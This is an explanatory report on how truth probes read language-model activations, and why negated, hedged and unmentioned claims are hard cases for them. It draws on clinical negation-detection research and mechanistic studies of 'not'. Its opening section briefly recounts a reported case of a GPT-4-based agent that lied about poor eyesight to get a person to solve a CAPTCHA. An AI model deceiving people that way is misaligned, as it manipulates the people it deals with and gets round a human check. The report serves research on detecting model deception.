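# How truth probes in language models handle negated, absent and hedged claims

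## What is a truth probe, and why are "not" and "possibly" hard cases for it?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. The probe never receives the text itself. The idea is that a model that learned many facts in training may also have, in those numbers, a usable sign of whether a new statement agrees with those facts.

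Researchers want such probes mainly because language models sometimes output falsehoods that they internally represent as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case documented by OpenAI, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to have poor eyesight, after writing in its private notes that it should make up an excuse. A working probe could flag such an output without the notes. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) calls truth probes used this way "lie detectors". *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) lists auditing, monitoring and after-the-fact investigation as uses for a robust one.

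Most of the experiments are less ambitious than that. They test whether a probe can separate true sentences from false ones, using short factual sentences that are undisputedly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites every token's vector, partly through attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball"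 came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) closely studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta. This model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. Anyone who trains a probe has to pick a token and a layer.

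Probes usually read the activation at the last token, because attention in these models runs only backwards and each position can draw only on the text up to that point. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that in "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" can contain information about the whole sentence.

Marks and Tegmark backed this choice with an experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, a prompt that asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", swapped individual activations from that run into the original, and measured how far each swap moved the answer towards "TRUE". The swaps that mattered were at the name of the city, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the end of the prompt, where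 the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark thought the activations at the end of the statement represented whether it was true, so they trained their probes there.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, doubt that the last token is always the right place to probe. A signal that arises at the word that settles the claim may change before the full stop. They also show that last-token probes give confident readings on words like "the" and "city", before the sentence contains a claim. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covered.

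### The linear probe and its truth direction

Most truth probes are linear. Write $h$ for the activation. The probe computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a weight vector of the same length as $h$. The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy activation with only two numbers, $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The dot product is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the sigmoid turns 2.5 into about 0.92, so the probe's reading is "probably true". A total of zero would give exactly 0.5. (Poulis and colleagues do without $b$ by subtracting the average activation first.)

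The vector $w$ can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The probe's output depends only on how far the activation lies along that arrow, so a shift at right angles to it doesn't change the output. This arrow is the truth direction, the direction in activation space along which a linear truth probe separates true from false statements. The name is slightly too strong, because anything that moves activations along the arrow changes the score, whether or not it has to do with truth.

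To train a probe by logistic regression, a researcher runs labelled statements through the model, stores one activation for each, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the outputs are close to the labels. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that on larger models this difference-in-means probe generalised about as well as the other probes they tested. Its direction also had more influence on the model's answers when they added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. With both methods, the researcher holds back some of the statements, often a fifth, for testing.

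Some early work used bigger classifiers, but Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that an expressive probe can learn the task by itself, in which case a high score reveals little about the language model.

### Scoring a probe: AUROC and d′

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, it gets four out of six right. If all the scores are halved, every statement falls below 0.5, so the probe labels them all false and gets three out of six right, although it ranks the statements exactly as before.

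AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off. The example has nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores lower in only one of them (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

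The other common score, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. It measures the gap between the average scores of the two groups in units of their standard deviation, on the assumption that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, calculates it from the AUROC:

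$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC})$$

where $z$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For an AUROC of 8/9, $z$ is 1.22 and d′ is 1.73. A d′ of zero means no separation. Like AUROC, d′ measures sensitivity and leaves out response bias, the general lean towards one answer. A perfect AUROC would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps it at a value that depends on the number of statements (3.64 for 100 pairs), and differences close to the cap mean little.

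Both scores can also fall below chance. If we swap the labels in the example, so that the false statements have the high scores, the AUROC becomes 1/9 and d′ becomes −1.73. An AUROC of 0 is therefore very informative, because it means perfect separation with the sign reversed. This is easy to fix in medical testing, where *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* advises clinicians with an AUROC below 0.5 to reverse the direction of the test, so that low values indicate disease. Reversing the direction doesn't fix a truth probe that ranks some kinds of sentence correctly and others in reverse, because it would also reverse the correct rankings.

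Truth probes can score very well on plain sentences. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a single direction to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, using the last token at layer 49. On 200 statements not used in the fitting, that direction reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models.

### One set of labels, two meanings

A high score shows that the probe has found something that correlates with truth in its test sentences, but this may not be truth itself. Training can produce any direction that separates the labels, and there may be several.

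Garg tested a classifier that used no language model, only the words and letter sequences of each sentence. It correctly labelled 99% of sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because a sentence of this form that opens with a big number is usually true. The same classifier got every sentence of the form "x is smaller than y" wrong. Garg's word-only classifiers stayed near chance on sentences about cities and countries, so a probe that succeeds on those sentences must be using something the model adds to the words. What the model adds might not be truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest it could be "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, so a direction that tracked association would also separate "Beijing is in China" from "Beijing is in Peru". von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes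 and found that many strongly tracked properties that often accompany truth, including how likely a response was and whether it followed instructions.

The core claim of a statement is what remains after removing negation and hedges. For example, the core claim of "Paris is not in Spain" is "Paris is in Spain". A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated.

| Statement | Polarity | Core claim | Is the core claim true? | Is the statement true? |
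|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | affirmative | Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain. | affirmative | Paris is in Spain | no | no |
| Paris is not in Spain. | negated | Paris is in Spain | no | yes |
| Paris is not in France. | negated | Paris is in France | yes | no |

The last two columns agree in the two affirmative rows. If every training sentence is affirmative, "the core claim is true" and "the statement is true" are the same label, so training cannot favour one over the other. Adding more affirmative sentences will not change this. A high score on held-out affirmative sentences will not show which property the probe has learned either, because a probe for either one would score well.

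The columns differ on the two negated rows. A probe that follows the truth of the statement has an AUROC of 1 on them. One that follows the core claim has an AUROC of 0, because it ranks the false "Paris is not in France" above the true "Paris is not in Spain". A probe that follows a mix of the two can score anywhere in between, including 0.5, so a chance-level result on negated sentences is weak evidence that the model does not represent which of them are true. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann reported below-chance results from tests on real models.

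Negation can also reverse the relationship between a sentence's truth and the probability of its text. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement about a city correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative sentences and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked probable text would therefore also tend to rank negated sentences in reverse, so one could not tell from the score alone whether it was tracking text probability or the truth of the core claim.

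### Hedges and missing information

The person testing a probe knows the right label for a claim negated with "not" but doesn't know it for a hedged claim. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists "may", "might", "perhaps", "possibly", "probably" and "seems" as typical hedges.

A probe's score on a hedged sentence can't be called right or wrong until the tester decides whether the label should reflect the truth of the core claim, the truth of the sentence as worded, or how well its confidence fits the evidence. "Paris is possibly in Spain" has a false core claim, but whether it is true as worded depends on what the speaker knows. It is wrong from someone with a map to hand, but a fair guess from someone who has never heard of Paris. "Paris is possibly in France" has a true core claim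 and is arguably true as worded, but it badly understates the evidence, so a tester who cares about well-judged confidence might mark it down. "It may rain in Paris tomorrow" can be a good statement whether or not it rains.

Some hedges suggest that a claim is true, and others suggest that it is false. The examples in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) range from "almost certain" to "unlikely" and "doubt that", and "It is unlikely that Paris is in Spain" works much like a negation. A probe could give hedged sentences a score near 0.5, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to tell the classes apart.

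Missing information raises the same difficulty, even without a special word in the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built statements around invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, as false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and as neither if both fall short. A linear probe cannot represent the last case. Its formula produces only the probability of "true" and assigns the remainder to "false", so the statement about the invented city is classified as one or the other. Statements about real places can cause the same trouble. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no basis for either classification, and the label "false" reflects geography rather than the model's knowledge.

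Information can also be missing from a text that the model has just read. The words "no fever" in a doctor's note are a stated absence, which makes "The patient has a fever" false. If the note never mentions fever, this is a non-mention and the question stays open, but a probe with two labels must still classify the sentence as true or false. Clinical language processing has long distinguished such cases, using the term "assertion status".

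## What has clinical language processing learned about negated and uncertain findings?

A keyword search of hospital records for "pneumonia" also returns every note that contains "no evidence of pneumonia". Such notes are common, because doctors write down what they looked for and did not find. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) calls these entries "pertinent negatives" and points out that many of the findings doctors describe most often are ones the patient does not have. Most search engines of the time could not filter out these notes because they did not index words like "no" and "not".

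The group, at the University of Pittsburgh, worked on this because it ran a program that selected patients for research studies by the phrases in their records. According to *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001), by the same group, the program's performance depended largely on correctly identifying whether the findings named in a report were present or absent.

Many tools newer than keyword search fetch passages from a patient's notes and pass them to a language model. Stinard (2026) argues in *ClinicalBench* that these tools still conflate "patient denies" with "patient has". Stinard tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about 43 hospital patients. Attaching an assertion status to each stored fact raised the model's accuracy on negation questions from 66% to 89%, but lowered it on questions about past illnesses from 42% to 12%. Both results are rough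 because the scoring program only looked for keywords and could mark both "pneumonia is absent" and "patient has pneumonia" as correct.

### NegEx and ConText

NegEx, the algorithm that Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, decides whether a sentence describes a finding as absent. It does no grammatical analysis and works on one sentence at a time:

1. A separate program marks the medical terms in the sentence by matching them against a standard vocabulary. It takes the longest match, so "nonspecific viral rash" is one term.
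2. NegEx sets aside phrases that only look like negation. "Gram negative" describes a type of bacterium, and "not ruled out" leaves a disease open.
3. It then searches for real negation phrases. Most of them, such as "no", "denies" and "no evidence of", come before the finding, but a few, such as "unlikely", come after it.
4. If no more than five words separate the phrase from a medical term, NegEx marks the term as absent.

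In "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", both "cyanosis" and "edema" fall within five words of "no", so NegEx marks both as absent. NegEx used 35 phrases in total, which its developers had collected largely by reading old reports.

Three physicians provided the correct answers for 1,235 terms in 1,000 sentences. NegEx found 77.8% of the terms they judged absent (recall) and was right about 84.5% of the terms it marked absent (precision). The group's older program, which negated everything from a negation phrase to the end of the sentence, had higher recall (88.3%) but lower precision (68.4%).

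The five-word window can be too short to reach the last items in a long list of absent findings. It can also be long enough to cross into the next clause, as in "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia". Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat), so the rule would wrongly mark it as absent.

Other errors involved meaning. When NegEx marked a finding absent because of the word "not", it was right only 58% of the time. "We did not detect an infection" and "We did not treat the infection" have nearly the same structure, but the patient has an infection only in the second case. "Versus" was on the list of negation phrases and was wrong all 16 times, because a phrase like "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses uncertainty between two diagnoses without ruling out either. Without that word, precision would have been 89%. The physicians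 had judged 164 of the 1,235 terms ambiguous, but NegEx could only label a term absent or not absent. Chapman and colleagues concluded that a more complete system would have to model uncertainty too.

Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) presented ConText as an extension of NegEx, but it handles scope differently. According to *ContextD*, a paper on a Dutch version, a trigger phrase applies to everything up to the end of the sentence unless a termination term comes first. In "no fever but a persistent cough", for example, "but" would end the scope of "no", and the cough would keep its default status. Triggers that follow a finding, such as "is ruled out", apply backwards towards the start of the sentence in the same way.

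Besides negation, ConText records whether a finding is the patient's or someone else's, and whether it is recent, historical or hypothetical. By default, it treats a finding as recent, not negated and the patient's own unless a trigger changes one of these values.

### Six statuses and an example note

In 2010 the US research programme i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran a public competition on assertion status. The organisers supplied hospital notes with the medical problems already marked, and each team's program had to give every problem one of six labels. Kim, Riloff and Meystre took part, and their paper *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (2011) lists the winning system's scores. The examples below are from the competition's data, as quoted in *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul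 and colleagues, 2025). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

| Status | Example | Share of test set | Winner's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "the patient became hypoxic" | 70.2% | 0.959 |
| Absent | "no evidence of diarrhea" | 19.5% | 0.942 |
| Possible | "likely embolic from carotid artery" (of a stroke) | 4.8% | 0.643 |
| Hypothetical | tablets to take "p.r.n. pain" (if pain occurs) | 3.9% | 0.884 |
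| Conditional | "short of breath with one flight of stairs" | 0.9% | 0.263 |
| Someone else's | "Mother suffer MI in her 50's" (a heart attack) | 0.8% | 0.824 |

The following invented note contains all six:

> Productive cough for a week. Denies chest pain. Gets short of breath on stairs. Leg swelling, likely due to heart failure. Father had a stroke at 60. X-ray: no pneumothorax, possible pneumonia. Paracetamol as needed for fever. Return if confusion develops.

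| Finding | Deciding words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| cough | none (default) | present |
| chest pain | "denies" | absent |
| shortness of breath | "on stairs" | conditional |
| leg swelling | none (default) | present |
| heart failure | "likely due to" | possible |
| stroke | "father had" | someone else's |
| pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | "no" | absent |
| pneumonia | "possible" | possible |
| fever | "as needed for" | hypothetical |
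| confusion | "return if" | hypothetical |

The doctor can see the leg swelling in this note and is unsure only about its cause, but the swelling is easy to mislabel as uncertain because it appears right next to "likely". Diabetes gets no label because the task covers only problems that appear in the text, and the note never mentions it.

### Why "possible" and "conditional" are hard

The winning system labelled 93.6% of the test mentions correctly, but labelling every problem "present" would have been right 70% of the time. "Present" and "absent" make up nearly 90% of the test set, so the overall score depends little on the other four classes. When Kim and colleagues gave all six classes equal weight, the average F1 of their own entry fell from 0.930 to 0.764.

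Rarity is only part of the explanation. Problems that belong to someone else were even rarer than conditional ones, but the winner's F1 on them was 0.824, against 0.263 for "conditional". *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, by Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, analyses the errors of their own strong entry from the US research organisation MITRE, which scored 0.934 overall. The system labelled 383 of the 883 "possible" problems and 112 of the 171 "conditional" ones as "present". Across all classes, 70% of its errors were problems wrongly labelled "present".

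The "conditional" class was hard for classifiers to learn partly because annotators applied it inconsistently. The guidelines counted allergies as conditional, presumably because the reaction depends on taking the drug, but Clark and colleagues found that annotators had labelled one drug allergy "present" and another "conditional" in sentences with almost the same wording.

The MITRE system scored well on other people's illnesses largely because it had learned where doctors write about relatives. Of the 113 such problems it labelled correctly, 104 were under the heading "Family History". It wrongly labelled 24 others as the patient's own, all in other parts of the notes, such as "Her brother had developed the typical rash". A truth probe may similarly learn close association instead of truth.

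Explicit training on cues and scopes, which might have been expected to fix "possible", added little to the MITRE team's system. The team trained a component on the radiology reports in BioScope, a public collection in which annotators marked each negating or hedging word and the stretch of text it applies to. BioScope also covers biology articles and abstracts, and it marks scopes without assigning a status to particular findings. In the competition, adding the scope information raised the system's F1 from 0.9287 to 0.9298, a difference that could easily be chance. Clark and colleagues suspected that the BioScope reports were too unlike the competition's notes. The component also drew some scopes too wide. In one report, the doctor wrote "question of" about lung nodules and later in the same list stated "multiple liver metastases" as fact. The component applied "question of" to both.

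### Newer classifiers

Kocaman and colleagues trained the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the i2b2 data and compared it with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024. The trained model scored 0.962 overall and GPT-4o scored 0.901. The gap was large for absent problems (0.975 against 0.891) and larger for hypothetical ones (0.911 against 0.677). Both models had trouble with problems labelled "possible", scoring 0.759 and 0.692. The best result on that class, 0.787, came from BioBERT, a much smaller model that they had also trained on the i2b2 labels.

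All seven authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells the software library that contains their models. The set-up favoured those models because they were trained on notes from the same source as the test notes, while GPT-4o got a prompt with one example. The licence also forbids sending i2b2 notes to a cloud service, so GPT-4o received versions with altered medical terms. The comparison reported no separate "conditional" score for either language model and used 12,592 test mentions instead of the original 18,550, so its results aren't exactly comparable with those from 2010. It is fair evidence that training on the task helps, but weak evidence about what a general model can do, especially a current one.

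Rules have not disappeared either. Stinard's ClinicalBench classifier uses 122 trigger patterns that build on NegEx and ConText, and has a seventh status, "historical". On 189 mentions from real hospital notes, it agreed with a physician 89.4% of the time, with an F1 of 0.970 for "absent". (Stinard sets this beside a NegEx precision of 94.5%, but that figure is NegEx's specificity, the share of findings not judged absent that it correctly left alone. Its precision was 84.5%.)

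The classifier found every mention that the physician had labelled "possible", but half of the mentions it gave that label were wrong. In 11 of its 20 errors, it applied a nearby hedge, such as "likely" or "concerning for", to a finding that the physician considered present. One of the faulty reference answers that it helped to produce for ClinicalBench marked the edema (swelling) in "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as uncertain, which is the leg-swelling trap from the invented note. The MITRE system mostly made the opposite error and missed uncertainty. These error counts come from a small sample labelled by Stinard, the physician who also built the system and founded a company that is exploring its use.

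### Accuracy drops on other hospitals' notes

With F1 scores of 0.94 and higher for "absent", negation might look like a solved problem. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, tested that impression on four collections of medical text. They ran a version of NegEx on all four and also trained classifiers to detect negation. SHARP contains radiology and breast cancer notes, and MiPACQ mixes clinical notes with encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions. The F1 scores for negated terms were:

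| Test collection | NegEx rules | Classifier trained on i2b2 | Classifier trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx test set | 0.953 | 0.954 | – |
| i2b2 | 0.821 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| MiPACQ | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| SHARP | 0.623 | 0.747 | 0.935 |

MiPACQ was hard even for a classifier trained on it, so its low scores are weak evidence about transfer. The evidence from SHARP is clearer. A classifier trained on SHARP notes scored 0.935 there, while NegEx and the i2b2 classifier lost much of their accuracy. The SHARP test set has only 48 negated terms, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for the small sample to explain. Training on the other three collections together brought the score on SHARP to 0.790, still far below 0.935.

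Training on more i2b2 notes kept improving accuracy on i2b2 itself but made little difference on SHARP and MiPACQ, where a classifier trained on a fifth of the notes did about as well as one trained on all of them. Someone who looked only at the i2b2 scores would have thought the classifier was still getting better at negation in general.

Some of the loss comes from different definitions. The i2b2 annotators, for example, marked "afebrile" (without fever) as an absent problem, while the other three collections did not, because the word contains no separate negation. Wu and colleagues checked several such differences, including the length and type of the medical terms, and none fully accounted for the drop. Performance also depends on the wording of the notes, even within a single document. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* cites one evaluation in which NegEx averaged 97% precision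 across ten kinds of report, and another in which its precision on pathology reports ranged from 19% to 84% depending on the section.

This may be why Wen, Wang and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* that there was no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform ConText. Trained classifiers comfortably beat the rules on notes like those they trained on, but a hospital without labelled notes of its own can't count on that advantage. A truth probe is also a trained classifier, so a good score on one set of negated sentences doesn't guarantee a good score on sentences with a different construction.

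### What carries over to truth probes

**A finding's status depends on the context of each mention.** Chapman and colleagues give the example of a patient who "was placed under neutropenic precautions" and two days later "was no longer neutropenic" (short of a type of white blood cell). The same word has two statuses in one sentence, and NegEx, which recorded a single answer per term, got it wrong. The relevant context is usually close by, and it can come before or after the finding. Kocaman and colleagues found that their language model did better with two sentences on either side of a finding than with the whole document.

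The choice of which token to probe matters because a negation can follow the finding, as in "viral infection is ruled out". Attention runs only backwards, so the activation at "infection" is the same as in "viral infection is confirmed", and no probe at that position could separate the two. Probing at the end of the sentence is a problem when the sentence contains findings with different statuses. For example, a single score cannot describe both findings in "No pneumothorax, possible pneumonia". The tester has to specify which claim the score is about, for instance by adding "The patient has pneumonia" after the note and probing that statement.

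**Negation and uncertainty are separate dimensions.** Annotators using the 2010 labels must choose between "absent" and "possible", and neither fits "probably no pneumonia" well. They must also choose between "absent" and "someone else's", though both apply to a note in the test data that reads "no bleeds or strokes in other family members". The guidelines gave priority to "someone else's", but the MITRE system labeled eight such cases "absent".

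Some later schemes separate negation from uncertainty. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* describes how i2b2's 2012 competition labelled each event as positive or negative, and separately as factual, conditional, possible or proposed. Microsoft's commercial service for medical text, one of the systems that Kocaman and colleagues tested, divides "possible" into positive, negative and neutral. However, *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models* (Ji, 2024) keeps "positive", "negated", "possible" and "hypothetical" on one scale of certainty, although it treats time and the person concerned as separate questions.

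A linear truth probe also places every claim on a single scale. "Possible pneumonia" and "probably no pneumonia" might both score near the middle, or the score might change with the negation but not the hedge. We can't tell which happens from sentences that vary only the hedge or only the negation.

**Assertion status records what the writer commits to, which may not be true.** If a doctor writes "no pneumonia" and a later scan shows pneumonia, "absent" is still the correct status for that mention. "Possible pneumonia" stays "possible" whatever the scan shows. Similarly, "Paris is in Spain" has the status "present", although it is false. An assertion classifier can therefore label every mention correctly without any information about whether the claims are true.

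So the high clinical scores for "absent" don't show that a truth probe should find negation easy. A probe that had learned only to distinguish asserted claims from denied ones would give high scores to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and low scores to their negations. On a balanced set of these four sentence types, its AUROC would be 0.5, even though it had identified every negation correctly. Clinical notes offer a kind of label that plain factual sentences lack, because a tester can judge what follows from the note without knowing anything else about the patient. Given the invented note, "The patient has a cough" is true, "The patient has chest pain" is false, and "The patient has pneumonia" is undecided.

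## How does a language model compute "not"?

A language model learned whatever it does with "not" by predicting text, unlike NegEx, which follows rules that people wrote. Researchers therefore have to work out the model's procedure by examining its activations and changing them.

Negation is difficult for a model that recalls facts largely by adding up the effects of separate words. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" raises the scores of words related to Italy and "country" raises the scores of countries, so "Italy" gets the highest total. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation* that addition fails for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Amphibian" raises the score of "frog", and "not" doesn't raise the score of any particular animal, so "frog" still comes out ahead. The model has to combine "not" with "amphibian" in some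 other way.

### What behavioural tests found

The first tests looked only at models' outputs, and many used BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in hidden words. In 2020, Kassner and Schütze argued that this kind of training does not teach negation well enough, and Ettinger found that BERT mostly ignored negation words when it filled in blanks. Zhou and colleagues cite later studies which found that some models trained this way do respond to negation if the prompt gives them enough context.

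Models that predict the next word had similar trouble. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave them unfinished sentences like "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured how much weight wrong answers such as "painkiller" had among their top guesses. In the GPT-Neo family, this error grew with model size. Placing the affirmative sentence before the negated one made the error much worse, because the models tended to repeat the word they had just read. On tests of reasoning with negation, only models trained to follow instructions did better than chance.

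Current models still make such mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated the original answer, which here would be "Madrid". The models may have read some of these questions charitably, since a person who saw that question on its own might take "not" for a typo. On logic problems that depend on a specified meaning of "not", *Not What You Meant* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every instance right. A model like Claude Sonnet 5 can therefore apply "not" perfectly in one setting and ignore it in another, and output scores alone can't explain why.

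### Suppression and construction

Zhou and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how a model completes prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of all words related to X, then lowers the scores of those with property Y. For an animal that is not an amphibian, it would raise the scores of all animals and then lower those of "frog" and "newt". Under the construction hypothesis, the model builds a representation of "not Y" as a concept of its own, which promotes the words that fit it, so "not an amphibian" would work somewhat like "mammal".

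The difference matters for a truth probe because the probe reads the model's activations. If the model only lowered the scores of certain words at the end, the rest of the activation could look much as it does for an affirmative sentence. A model that constructed the negated meaning would have that meaning in its activations, at least in some layers and at some tokens.

To decide between the hypotheses, Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of prompts by phrasing 162 questions four ways each. One prompt in each pair contains a negation ("An animal that is not an amphibian is a"), and the other usually has "indeed" in its place. Each pair also has two one-word answers, such as "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the affirmative one. The topics include plants, planets and operating systems. They tested six open base models of about 7 billion parameters, which had been trained to predict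 text but not to act as chat assistants.

### Wrong answers, but a consistent response

Before a model converts its last activation into probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Write $\ell_P(t)$ for the logit of token $t$ after prompt $P$. The lead of "dog" over "frog" is then

$$\Delta(P) = \ell_P(\text{dog}) - \ell_P(\text{frog})$$

The model is accurate on the negated prompt $P_-$ if $\Delta(P_-) > 0$. It is sensitive to the negation if $\Delta(P_-) > \Delta(P_+)$, where $P_+$ is the affirmative prompt. Suppose "frog" leads by 5 after "indeed" and by 1 after "not". The model gets the negated prompt wrong, but it counts as sensitive because the lead is smaller after "not".

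| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

All six models did well on affirmative prompts and got about half of the negated prompts wrong, but adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. The pattern held when Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and wrong answers per prompt instead of using one of each.

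Sensitivity is a lenient measure. If "not" merely made a model less confident, the lead of "frog" would shrink, and the model would count as sensitive without having processed the negation. But lower confidence alone can't reverse the lead, and reversals were common. Llama-3.1 preferred the right answer on 95.2% of affirmative prompts and 50.5% of negated ones, so it must have been right on both prompts, which requires a reversal, in at least 45.7% of the pairs.

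An accuracy near 50% could mean that the models were guessing. Zhou and colleagues checked this with OLMo-2, whose developers published copies of the model from different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply, then rose to its final level, whereas a guessing model would have stayed near 50%. The dip suggests that the model first learned which words go together, such as "amphibian" and "frog", and that these associations later competed with what it learned about "not".

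### From "not" to an answer in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues traced how two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compute "not". This section describes the Llama model, which has 32 layers. In each layer, attention consists of many separate units called heads, and a feed-forward part then processes each token's vector on its own.

**"Not" reaches Y in the first few layers.** The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones using the activation at the last token of Y ("amphibian"). The classifier was almost perfect by layer 4, so early attention has copied information about "not" to the word it negates. This doesn't show that the model has combined "not" with the meaning of "amphibian", because the classifier would succeed even if the activation only recorded that "not" came earlier.

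**Attention around layer 14 carries the result to the end of the prompt.** The model forms its answer at the last token, so information about the negated phrase has to reach that token. To find out which layers move it, the researchers switched off attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Their method, Attention Sink, uses the fact that an inactive head usually attends to the first token of the text, a start marker with no content. They let the last token attend only to that marker and itself, which blocked attention to the rest of the prompt. These two tokens already receive 79.5% of the last token's attention in the normal model, so the restriction is a fairly small change. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the researchers applied the restriction around layer 14. Replacing the attention output there with the output from the affirmative prompt gave a matching result.

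**The attention output promotes words that fit "not Y".** The researchers read this output with the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and lists the tokens it would promote. The list included "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then checked the ten most promoted tokens at each of layers 10 to 18 for words related to "not Y". It found at least one in more than 80% of examples, most often at layer 14. It also checked the most demoted tokens for words related to Y, which would be evidence of suppression, and found some in just over 30% of examples. For "Europe", these included "Europeans" and "european".

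Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both mechanisms and that construction matters more. The examples make construction convincing, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. One related token out of 90 was enough to count as evidence, and the annotator's instructions include sample reasoning in which "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable". The comparison also measures how often each kind of evidence appeared rather than how much each mechanism changes the answer.

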